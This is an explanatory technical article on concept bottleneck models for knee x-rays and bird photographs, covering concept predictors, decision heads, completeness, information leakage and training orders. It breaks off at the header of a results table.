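# Concept predictors and decision heads: separating perception from reasoning in concept-based models

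## What a concept predictor and a decision head are

A concept-based model is a neural network that computes its answer from properties a person can name, called *concepts*. Given a knee x-ray, such a model first estimates how far the joint space has narrowed and whether there are bone spurs. It then uses those estimates to compute a severity grade for osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease. An ordinary image classifier computes the grade from the pixels through intermediate quantities that have no names. The *concept predictor* is the part of a concept-based model that maps the image to concepts, and the *decision head* is the part that maps the concepts to the grade.

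Researchers were already building models of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks and is the source of the knee example. Interest has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, of which 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

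### The model as a formula

Koh and colleagues write the model as two functions, one inside the other:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is the concept predictor and f is the decision head. The predictor outputs a list of k predicted concept values, ĉ, and the head turns that list into a predicted label, ŷ. (The hat marks a prediction; c and y without hats are the true values.) Only g takes x as input, so in the knee model, where k is 10, the head receives ten numbers and nothing else about the x-ray. A model whose head receives only the predicted concept values is a *concept bottleneck model*, or CBM.

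The two parts usually differ a lot in size. For the knees, Koh and colleagues used an 18-layer image network as g and a three-layer network as f. To identify birds, they used a single linear layer as f. Training requires images with both concept annotations and labels, and a builder can train the parts separately, one after the other, or together. After training, the model takes only the image as input.

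Papers use different names for the concept predictor and the decision head. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls them the "concept encoder" and "label predictor". Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, use "concept extractor" and "inference layer", and Knab and colleagues use "encoder" and "predictor". The letters that denote the parts also vary between papers. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), f is the concept predictor and g is the head.

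*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) uses the names "encoder", "concept head" and "task head". The names do not make clear that both heads take the encoder's output as input. The concept head predicts each concept from one component of that output, while the task head uses the output itself. The number a user reads as "bone spur" can therefore differ from the number that reaches the task head.

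*Concept accuracy* is how often g(x) matches the concept annotations, and *task accuracy* is how often f(g(x)) matches the true label. A model that predicts a bone spur on a knee without one has made a concept error, even if it predicts the right grade. For the knees, Koh and colleagues treat both predictions as regression and report root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and recorded values. For the birds, they report the share of wrong answers.

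### What passes from the concept predictor to the head

Take the concept "has a bone spur". A *hard* concept value is 1 or 0: the model computes a probability and rounds it at 0.5. A *soft* value keeps the number, say a probability of 0.8, or the unbounded score from which the model computed that probability. (The usual conversion from a score s is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes any real number into the range between 0 and 1.)

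An *embedding* is a whole vector for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors for each concept from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and mix them according to the predicted probability p̂:

ĉ = p̂ c⁺ + (1 − p̂) c⁻

Both vectors depend on the particular x-ray, so the head can receive different vectors for two knees with the same 0.8 for "bone spur". This is one way concept values can carry information beyond the concept itself.

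Espinosa Zarlenga's general form covers all these cases. The concept predictor outputs m numbers for each of the k concepts, and a separate scoring function turns them into k probabilities for the user to read. In the simplest model, m is 1 and the scoring function changes nothing, so the user and the decision head get the same numbers. With embeddings, m is larger, and the user reads a summary of what the head receives.

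In an *intervention*, a person changes a concept value by hand and the head computes the label again. For example, a radiologist who realises that an apparent bone spur is an artefact of the image can set that concept to 0 and see what grade results. With hard values or probabilities, she overwrites the number. With unbounded scores, no finite value means "certainly present", because the sigmoid reaches exactly 1 only at infinity. Koh and colleagues therefore use the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". With embeddings, the user sets p̂ instead. If the model gave the bone spur a probability of 0.1 and the radiologist sets it to 1, the head receives c⁺ in place of a mixture that was nine-tenths c⁻.

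An intervention changes a number inside the model but does not change the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. If so, making a knee swell would not affect its arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve the predicted grade.

### Complete concept sets

A concept set is *complete* if, given the true concepts, nothing else in the input helps predict the label. For the knees, this would mean that someone who knew the ten concept values could learn nothing more about the grade from the x-ray.

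The formal version uses *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If two quantities have nothing to do with each other, their mutual information is zero. Write Y for the label, X for the input and C for the true concepts, and let H(Y|C) stand for the uncertainty about the label that remains when one knows the concepts. The extra information in the image is then

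I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

and the concept set is complete when I(Y;X|C) = 0. In practice researchers settle for a value close to zero.

Suppose that knees with one particular combination of ten readings split evenly between grade 2 and grade 3, so the concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the grade. If the x-ray settles the grade, perhaps because it shows a cyst and cysts are not on the list of concepts, then the image adds a full bit of information and the concept set is incomplete. But the split could also come from radiologists who grade borderline knees more or less at random. The image would then add nothing, and the concept set would be complete for these knees even though nobody could be sure of the grade. A complete concept set therefore only has to predict the label as well as the image and the concepts would together.

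Other papers state the condition differently. Knab and colleagues say every CBM assumes that the label is independent of the input given the concepts. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) states it as I(X;Y) ≤ I(C;Y), meaning that the concepts are at least as informative about the label as the image is. These two conditions agree whenever one can read the concepts off the image, but they can differ when annotators recorded something the image does not show.

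The word "complete" comes from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which measures how much of a trained network's behaviour a set of concepts explains. To compute the completeness score, take the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone and the accuracy of the full network, subtract chance accuracy from each, and divide the first result by the second. A score of 1 means that the concepts recover all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing.

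They also show that a nearly complete set of concepts can predict the label no better than chance. If several concepts behave like independent coin tosses, and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are true, then all the concepts together determine the label exactly. But if any one is missing, the best possible guess is right only half the time, so the score falls from 1 to 0.

Real tasks are rarely that brittle, but a single concept can matter a great deal. In *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a system for grading knee x-rays, removing the evidence on joint-space narrowing cut recall on grade 4 (the share of true grade-4 knees graded correctly) from 88% to 0%, and recall on grade 3 from 76% to 19%. These drops measure how heavily one grader relies on one concept, not mutual information, but they give some idea of how much a missing concept can hurt performance.

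### The knee and bird datasets

Two datasets recur in this literature, and their concept labels came about in very different ways.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), an American study that ran from 2004 to 2015 with 4,796 participants aged 45 to 79, according to the review *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023). Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations from 4,172 participants, each of one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity, which runs from 0 to 4. The ten concepts are bone spurs (osteophytes) at four sites in the joint, sclerosis (hardening of the bone) at the same four sites, and joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer sides. All are *ordinal*, meaning they have ordered degrees instead of being yes or no.

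Radiologists labelled the concepts image by image, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. They also use these concepts directly when they assign the grade, which makes the list a natural one, but it may be incomplete. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other concepts, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training images showed no sign of them.

Some of the "true" values are also assumptions. Apart from joint-space narrowing, OAI assessed the concepts only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero. The concepts then did not distinguish most grade-0 knees from grade-1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades and used a four-level label.

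Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the task is to name the species. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, lists 312 binary attributes per image, and the technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, sorts them into 28 groups such as belly colour. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds, and the annotations are noisy. One worker might call a belly red and another "rufous", a reddish brown.

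Koh and colleagues cleaned this up by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species after the vote. Later papers often reuse this version.

After the vote, every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept values, even if the wing is out of sight or the bird's sex or age gives it different plumage. If no two species share all 112 values, the concepts identify the species, and I(Y;X|C) is zero by construction.

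In their 2022 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use CUB as their example of a complete concept set. Their incomplete example is CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with six concepts and 256 classes. Six yes-or-no concepts allow only 64 combinations, so no head could tell all the classes apart given only the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incompleteness as normal outside the benchmarks, because annotation is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need.

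Caltech also warns that CUB's photographs overlap with ImageNet, a large image collection on which many vision networks are first trained. Koh and colleagues started from such a network, so their bird accuracies may be slightly inflated.

### Networks that predict concepts on the side

A network can predict concepts without using them to predict the label. In a *multi-task* network, one shared body computes features of the image, and separate outputs predict the concepts and the label from those features. Koh and colleagues draw this as c ← x → y, where a CBM would be x → c → y. The multi-task network may report "bone spur: yes, grade: severe", which looks to a user like the output of a CBM. But no path leads from the reported concept to the grade, so the grade does not change if the radiologist changes "yes" to "no".

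Task accuracy does not show the difference. Koh and colleagues trained a multi-task network for comparison, and it misclassified 16.2% of the birds, against 19.9% for their best CBM. On the knees, the two performed almost equally, with errors of 0.425 and 0.418 respectively on the four-level grade.

In an intermediate design, the head receives both the predicted concepts and the image. Editing a concept can then change the label, but the image gives the head a *side channel*, a path for information that bypasses the named concepts. If the radiologist sets "bone spur" to 0, the head can still detect the spur from the pixels.

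## What separating the two parts is meant to achieve

Because the head receives only the concepts, it can't use any information in the image that they leave out. Builders accept this limitation because they hope to get a modular model, one whose parts they can test, repair and swap separately. That hope involves at least six different claims, and a model can satisfy some but not others.

### Six claims

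The most basic claim is that a builder can test each part alone. She can compare the concept predictor's bone-spur readings with the radiologists', and she can feed the radiologists' readings to the head and check the grades it produces. This is harder with an ordinary network, because nobody knows which of its internal quantities, if any, stands for bone spurs. One can train a *probe*, a small model that predicts each concept from the network's internal activity. When Koh and colleagues did this on the bird data, the probes got about 9% of the concept values wrong, against 3% for the CBMs.

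A builder should also be able to tell which part caused a particular mistake. Suppose the model assigns grade 3 to a knee whose correct grade is 2, and the builder replaces the ten predicted concept values with the true ones. If the head now computes grade 2, the concept predictor was at fault. If it still computes grade 3, the fault seems to lie in the head. Knab and colleagues call this structured debugging, and it lets the builder repair one part instead of retraining everything. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) further argues that wrong labels can be traced back to wrong concepts because the head is usually simple, such as a single linear layer. But a simple head can also be wrong. For example, a linear layer cannot compute a label that is 1 when an odd number of concepts are true and 0 otherwise, even if all the concept values are correct.

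Separating the two parts is also meant to let users improve the label by correcting wrong concept values by hand. The design guarantees only that they can overwrite a value. In Koh and colleagues' tests, replacing wrong values with the right ones usually, but not always, improved the label.

If people already know how the concepts determine the label, the builder can write that rule into the head instead of training the head to learn it from examples. A model that combines a neural concept predictor with logical rules in the head is a *neuro-symbolic predictor*. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested what this adds, using vision-language models, networks that take images and text as input. One of their three tasks shows a row of handwritten 0s and 1s, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. They fine-tuned the networks on images with few objects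 and tested them on images with more. The networks did well on images like those in training but failed on images with more objects, although the rule was the same and was written out in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues then used a vision-language model only to name the digits and had a fixed logic circuit compute the answer. On the larger images, this beat the other approaches in all three tasks. Two of those approaches also split perception from reasoning, but they used a language model to reason or write a program, and their results varied by task. The improvement therefore depended on the exact rule as well as the split. But an exact rule passes on every concept error. If the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the circuit's answer for a row of seven digits is right only about 93% of the time.

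Sometimes people know only part of the rule that connects concepts to labels. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lets a designer draw a graph of which concepts may influence which labels, and the model restricts the flow of information accordingly. The relations guide the predictions without strictly limiting them, so the method can also work with an incomplete concept set.

The fifth claim is that a builder can replace or reuse either part. A hospital with a new x-ray machine might train a new concept predictor and keep the head, or keep the concept predictor and use its readings for a different diagnosis. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason for its two-stage design, in which the same predicted properties can feed different reasoning programs and a builder can pick the best one for the job.

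Finally, a concept-based model might need less training data. A head that turns ten numbers into a grade has much less to learn than a network that turns pixels into a grade. The concept annotations also give the concept predictor more to learn from in each image.

### The premises behind them

These claims rest on four premises:

- The head receives nothing but the concept values.
- The values mean what their names say, also on new kinds of input.
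- The concept set is complete.
- The head's rule is right when it gets the true concepts.

Not every claim needs all four.

| Claim | Head receives only concepts | Values mean what their names say | Concepts are complete | Head's rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each part alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Assign an error to one part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct a value and get a better label | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
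| Put a known rule into the head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the concept predictor and keep the head | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep the concept predictor and use a new head | No | Yes | For the new task | For the new head |
| Learn from less data | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The parts can be tested even if the head is wrong, since the test is meant to check the head. Assigning an error to one of the parts, however, requires a complete concept set. If the head still outputs grade 3 for a grade-2 knee when given the true readings, its rule may be wrong, or the x-ray may show something that is not among the ten concepts. In the second case neither part is at fault, and the builder needs to add a concept.

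Replacing predicted concept values with true ones can improve the label on average even if the concept set is incomplete, though it cannot always make the label right. Correction depends more on the decision head having learned a correct rule. A head that has adapted to the predictor's systematic errors, for instance by discounting bone spurs because the predictor reports too many of them, may do worse when given the true values. That head would have the same problem if the hospital replaced the concept predictor with a better one.

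The last row is marked "partly" because its goal is less demanding. Extra useful information in a value called "bone spur" does no harm if the builder only wants accurate labels from fewer images, but it does if she wants to correct that value or use it for another diagnosis.

High concept accuracy supports the premise about meaning but does not prove it. Koh and colleagues note that a model can learn a spurious correlation and still score well if the validation data contain the same correlation. Suppose that most of the x-rays showing bone spurs in a dataset came from one clinic, whose machine leaves a mark in the corner of the image. A network that had learned to detect the mark would score well for bone spurs on that dataset but poorly on x-rays from elsewhere.

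There is a more general objection to the completeness premise. *Position* (2025), a paper on vision-language systems, accepts that a clean separation helps interpretability but argues that the main question is whether enough information passes through the interface between the modules. It presents evidence that current interfaces lose too much information for tasks that depend on fine visual detail. This evidence doesn't come from CBMs, but a short list of named concepts is an even narrower interface.

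### What the architecture guarantees

The formula ŷ = f(g(x)) guarantees only the first of the four premises, that the label depends on the image entirely through the concept values. Two x-rays with exactly the same concept values therefore get the same grade, but the formula doesn't limit what information those values can contain.

Identifying one of 200 bird species takes less than eight bits. A hard concept value holds at most one bit, but computers commonly store a soft value as a 32-bit number. The later digits of a single "black wing" score could therefore encode the species, for example with 0.8012 for a crow and 0.8037 for a blackbird, while a user would read both as "probably a black wing". Whether training puts information there has to be tested. Knab and colleagues expect that when a concept set is incomplete, the model either loses information that matters for the label or passes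 it through inside the concept values. The second outcome is *leakage*, which means that the values carry information beyond what the true values of those concepts carry.

In the "Minimal CBM" of Almudévar and colleagues, each representation must predict its concept, as usual, but the concept must also predict the representation. If knowing whether the wing is black is enough to predict the representation, the representation can contain little other information, such as the species.

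Hard concept values leave less room for extra information than soft ones, but the architecture does not fix their meaning either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. The car can confuse the two concepts and still stop whenever it should.

### From attributes to concept bottlenecks

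The earliest of these models were built for reuse. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling's *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (2009) describes a way to recognise kinds of animals for which there were no training photographs. They trained a system to recognise attributes that many animals share, such as shape and colour, so the training images could come from other species or even from unrelated collections. The system could then recognise a new animal from a person's description of its attributes, without further training. Their dataset had over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animals, and the descriptions came from an existing table of how strongly people associate each animal with 85 attributes. In today's terms, that table supplied the rule in the decision head, so a new animal could be added by adding a row to the table.

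In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used attributes to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for properties such as "moustache" and "eyeglasses" and tested each one alone. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% for wavy hair to 95.5% for whether the photograph was in colour. A final classifier compared the scores of the two faces. The method reduced the error rate on a standard benchmark by about 24% relative to the best earlier method.

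This system already had two of today's difficulties. First, the final classifier received the attribute classifiers' raw scores, numbers between −1 and 1, instead of yes-or-no answers. Second, Kumar and colleagues thought that many clues to a person's identity are hard to put into words, so they also trained classifiers to detect whether, for example, someone's nose resembled that of a particular reference person. Using both kinds of classifier increased the reduction in error to about 32%, so the list of plain attributes was evidently incomplete.

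Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, separated the parts more strictly. Their system answers questions such as "How many red cubes are there?" about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple solid shapes. One network turns the image into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Another network turns the question into a short program, and ordinary Python code, which has no access to the image, runs the program on the table. Yi and colleagues describe vision and language understanding as "fully" disentangled from reasoning.

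The system answered 99.8% of the questions correctly. It learned to read images from 4,000 examples and to write programs from 270 annotated ones, three for each of the 90 templates behind the questions. The researchers then trained the program-writing network further on the full set of questions and answers, rewarding it when the final answer was right, so the figure of 270 understates the data it used. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of annotated programs and was only 74.4% with 90 of them.

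A network without this separation also scored high, reaching 98.9% without using annotated programs. But reading the programs revealed errors that did not show in the scores. An earlier system that also wrote programs, but ran them with a neural network, often reached the right answer through a long, incorrect program. It recovered only half of the correct programs after training on 9,000 annotated ones, while Yi and colleagues' system recovered 88% after training on 500.

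CLEVR is an unusually favourable case for the modularity argument. A computer generated the questions from the same properties that the table lists, so the concepts are complete, and the code in the head implements the right rule by design. With knee x-rays, the concepts may be incomplete and the head may implement the wrong rule.

Koh and colleagues brought the idea to such tasks in 2020, after several specialised systems, including one for diagnosing retinal disease, had already used named intermediate steps. Their method resizes one layer of any image network to have one unit for each concept, and adds a penalty during training whenever a unit differs from its annotation.

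### Early tests on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the claim about data by retraining their models on smaller and smaller samples. For the knee task, they used a *sequential* CBM, in which the concept predictor is trained first and the head then learns from its outputs. With about 25% of the data, it performed as well as a standard network trained on all of it.

A quarter of the 25,049 observations in the full training and validation set is about 6,300. Each observation in the CBM's sample came with ten concept values and a grade, so the CBM used about 69,000 recorded values, while the standard network used about 25,000 grades. The CBM therefore needed fewer x-rays but more labels. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be a good trade in medicine, because a new image may require an expensive or invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an existing image can add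 a few annotations with little extra work.

There was no comparable gain on the bird data. The standard network was more accurate than the sequential CBM at every sample size, and more accurate than the *independent* CBM, whose head learns from the true concepts. Only the *joint* CBM, whose two parts learn together, did slightly better than the standard network when data were scarce. One possible reason is that the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept values, so the concepts add no information to a training photograph's species label, whereas a radiologist's reading of a particular knee does add information to its grade.

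A second experiment bears on whether concept values keep their meaning on new kinds of input. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds to make the TravelingBirds dataset. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so a cuckoo might always appear on a forest path. In the test images, they shuffled the pairings, so a cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop.

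The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the joint and independent CBMs misclassified 48.2% and the sequential CBM 49.6%. On the original photographs the standard network did better, with an error rate of 17.5% compared with between 19.9% and 24.3% for the CBMs. Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage on the test birds to species sharing concepts. Black wings appear on many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background predicts wing colour poorly even though it predicts species perfectly.

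The CBMs still got almost half of the birds wrong, and their concept errors were about twice as high as on the original photographs, around 7% compared with a little over 3%. The separation reduced the damage, but the concept predictor was still affected. Koh and colleagues warn that the result depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing, and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. For example, if every white-bellied species in the training images had appeared against the sea, a network could have learned to treat the sea as a sign of a white belly.

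### When concepts should save data

Koh and colleagues also calculated how much data the concepts save in a simple case. The input is a list of d normally distributed numbers. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise with variance σC², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σY². An independent CBM estimates the two sets of weights with two linear regressions, while a standard model uses one regression to predict the label directly from the input.

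Even the best possible predictor makes some errors here, because of the noise. A model's *excess error* is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that minimum. As the number of training examples n grows without limit, the ratio of the two excess errors obeys

(excess error of the CBM) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ ((k/d)σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²)

The standard model estimates d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise, so for large n its excess error is about d(σY² + σC²)/n. The CBM's concept predictor also has d inputs but is affected only by the concept noise, which contributes about dσC²/n. Its head is affected by the label noise but has only k weights to estimate, which contributes at most kσY²/n. The bound is the sum of the CBM's two contributions divided by the standard model's excess error.

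Suppose there are 100 times as many inputs as concepts, so that k/d = 0.01, and σY² = 1. If the concept noise is low, with σC² = 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1 = 0.10. Because both excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, the standard model would need about ten times as many examples to come equally close to the best possible predictor. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, with σC² = 1, the bound is 1.01/2, or about 0.5, and the standard model would need only about twice as many examples. Using fewer concepts would hardly help in that case, because concept noise accounts for almost all of the CBM's excess error.

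The result assumes that all the relationships are linear and that the noise is normal and independent of the input. The squares of the weights that produce the label sum to 1 (‖b‖² = 1), and the weights that produce the concepts form perpendicular directions of length 1 (BᵀB = I). The CBM's two regressions use separate datasets of n examples each, while the standard model gets one dataset of n. The result also assumes completeness, meaning that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, and a head with the right form to learn the rule. Under these assumptions, k cannot exceed d, so the bound never rises above 1 and the CBM cannot do worse than the standard model. On the original bird photographs, however, all three CBMs did worse than the standard network.

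The knee data fit the theory better, but it is unclear whether they meet its condition of low concept noise. Two radiologists graded each knee, and a third settled some of their disagreements, but a single radiologist read the bone spurs and sclerosis. Reading errors also differ from the noise in the formula, which carries over from a concept into the label. Misreading a bone spur does not change how severe the arthritis is.

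## Building the two parts: concept values, training order and type of head

Koh and colleagues' calculation assumes that the concept values are plain numbers, that the builder trains the two parts independently, and that the head is linear. A builder can choose differently on each point, and each choice affects the model's accuracy and how separate its parts are.

### Hard values, probabilities and unbounded scores

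Hard values leave the least room for hidden information, but they discard the concept predictor's uncertainty. If the predictor assigns one wing a 0.51 probability of being black and another 0.99, the head receives a 1 for both.

Rounding also makes training harder. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. When a probability moves from 0.80 to 0.81, the rounded value stays at 1, so the gradient is zero and an error in the predicted label can't be used to correct the concept predictor. Workarounds exist, but hard values are best suited to training the two parts separately.

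Most CBMs use continuous concept values, according to Knab and colleagues. These can be probabilities or unbounded scores. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, a joint model whose head received scores misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 22.4% when the head received probabilities. They suspect that the sigmoid, which converts scores to probabilities, makes training harder. It is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1, so gradients shrink there.

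Scores also give the head a wider range of values than probabilities do. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 both mean "black wing" to a user and differ by only 0.01, but the corresponding scores are 4.6 and 9.2, so a linear head responds twice as strongly to the second. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from easier training and how much from this wider range.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* compares an ordinary CBM, which uses continuous concept values, with two models that use hard ones. One predicts the concepts in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones, and the other learns which concepts tend to occur together. On the bird data, the ordinary CBM had 73.8% accuracy on species but only 80.9% on concepts. The sequence model had 67.0% on species and 94.2% on concepts, and the co-occurrence model had 70.6% and 90.3%. Choosing by task accuracy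 alone would therefore have selected the model with the least accurate concepts. The three models differ in more than rounding, so rounding may not explain the whole gap.

### Concept embeddings

A *concept embedding model* (CEM), the design from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, mixes a "present" vector c⁺ and an "absent" vector c⁻ for each concept. An image network turns the photograph into one list of numbers, and two small layers per concept turn that list into the two vectors. A scoring function shared by all concepts then uses both vectors to compute the probability p̂ that sets the mixture. The model joins the mixed vectors end to end and passes them to the head, usually a single linear layer.

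With 28 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the head receives 448 numbers, where an ordinary CBM's head would receive 28.

The two parts train jointly. During training, a method called *RandInt* replaces each p̂ with the true value at random, a quarter of the time. This trains the head on the pure c⁺ and c⁻ vectors that it will receive when a person corrects a concept.

All the models in this study predicted the concepts about equally well, but the CEM predicted the labels more accurately than models with hard values or probabilities, by up to 45% on a synthetic task called Dot. Each of Dot's two concepts is whether a hidden arrow points the same way as its own reference arrow, and the label is whether the two hidden arrows point the same way as each other. The concepts are incomplete because they do not fully determine the label. On the celebrity faces, whose concepts are also incomplete,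 the CEM was even about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

XOR, a simpler task, helps to show where the extra accuracy comes from. Its label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true, which is the odd-number rule that a linear head cannot compute. If c⁺ and c⁻ were the same for every input, the CEM's linear head would have the same limit as an ordinary CBM's. The CEM did much better than the ordinary CBMs here, so its vectors must vary with the input in ways that help predict the label. The concept predictor was therefore doing some of the head's reasoning.

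In the bird data, too, photographs with similar vectors for "has white wings" tended to show the same kind of bird, so that vector also carried information about the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then trained a CEM on 28 of the 112 bird concepts. A simple linear model could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the vectors are more interpretable. The extra information helps someone who wants to reuse the features, but it is less useful to someone who needs the value called "white wings" to be about white wings only.

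### Side channels and hybrid bottlenecks

When the concept set is incomplete, the head is usually given extra inputs that aren't tied to named concepts. A *hybrid bottleneck* adds these alongside the concept values, so the head receives k + γ numbers, of which k have concept annotations and γ can encode any information that helps predict the label. A side channel does much the same through a separate route from the image network to the head.

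*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses eight concepts for a dataset of clothing photographs with ten equally common classes. Six of the concepts link directly to classes. "Tops", for instance, covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. These six concepts sort the ten classes into six groups, and a head can predict at most one class per group correctly, so it cannot exceed 60% accuracy even with the true concepts. The paper's model, CREAM, reached 57.1% without a side channel and 92.4% with one, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary image network.

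The ordinary CBM scored 91.2% on this task without a side channel. That is far above the 60% ceiling, so its concept values must have carried information that the true concepts do not. Adding a side channel did not improve its accuracy.

CREAM's side channel has two features meant to limit its influence. It supplies one number per class, which affects only that class. During training, the whole channel is switched off at random, with a probability the builder sets, so that the head has to learn to work from the concepts. The builder can also switch it off after training to get a prediction from the concepts alone.

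To measure how far a model depends on its concepts, the paper estimates how much the concepts and the side channel each contribute to predictive performance, and calculates the concepts' share:

CCI = φ_concepts / (φ_concepts + φ_side)

CCI stands for *concept channel importance*, and each φ is one route's estimated contribution. The paper recommends a CCI above 0.5, which is lenient, since a model could meet it with almost half of its performance coming from unnamed numbers. Training with the channel for these numbers switched off more often raised CCI. Task accuracy is a poor guide to CCI because, on incomplete concept sets, accuracy stayed close to an ordinary network's even when that channel was off for almost all of training.

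Hybrid bottlenecks have responded less well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a hybrid model with as many numbers in its bottleneck as a CEM was similarly accurate, but correcting its concept values had little effect on the predicted labels, apparently because the head had learned to rely on the unnamed numbers instead.

### Three training orders

Let L_C be the error on one concept and L_Y the error on the label. The index i runs over the training images and j over the concepts. In independent training, the builder fits the two parts separately:

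g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

In sequential training, the builder fits g in the same way, freezes it, and fits the head to its outputs:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

In joint training, both parts change together to reduce a single sum:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

The important difference is which errors reach the concept predictor. In the first two orders, only concept errors do. In joint training, label errors pass back through the head as well. Take a yes-or-no concept with score s, probability p̂ and true value c. With the usual loss for such concepts, cross-entropy, the gradient on the score is

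∂L_Y/∂s + λ(p̂ − c)

and training moves s in the opposite direction. Independent and sequential training have no first term.

Suppose a bird's wing is black (c = 1), the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and λ is 0.01. The concept term is then 0.01 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.001, which pushes the score up only weakly. If a lower value for "black wing" would help the head pick the right species, the label term might be +0.05, and the score would fall even though the wing is black. The concept term grows in size as the probability falls, but never exceeds λ.

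The weight λ controls how much the label loss can change the concept predictions. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has concept names but isn't trained to match them. The result approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit, because the concept errors dominate the loss.

Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare. Koh and colleagues add up the errors over all concepts, so their λ of 0.01 gives the 112 bird concepts a combined weight of 1.12. Averaging the errors instead would require λ = 1.12 for the same balance. For the ten knee concepts, they used λ = 1. In both cases, they picked the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

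### The mismatch in independent training

An independently trained head learns from true concept values but receives predicted ones when it is used. Suppose a species has three distinctive features, and a linear head has learned to add 10 points for each and accept the species if the total is above 25. With true values, a bird with all three features scores 30 and a bird with two scores 20, so the rule classifies both correctly. But if the concept predictor gives each of the first bird's three features a probability of 0.8, the total is only 24 and the head rejects the bird, even though every probability is on the correct side of 0.5.

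Rounding would fix this example, because the head would again receive three 1s. It would not help when the predictor is plainly wrong about a feature, because the head was trained only on correct values.

Sequential training addresses both problems by training the head on the predictor's actual outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) presents it as the compromise because the head trains on the kind of values it will receive, and label errors cannot distort the concepts. Some mismatch can remain because a network usually predicts concepts better on its training images than on new ones, so the head may learn to rely too heavily on the predicted concepts. A builder can reduce this mismatch by training the head on predictions for images the concept predictor has not seen.

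### What the three orders achieved

Koh and colleagues' results from 2020 remain a useful baseline. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
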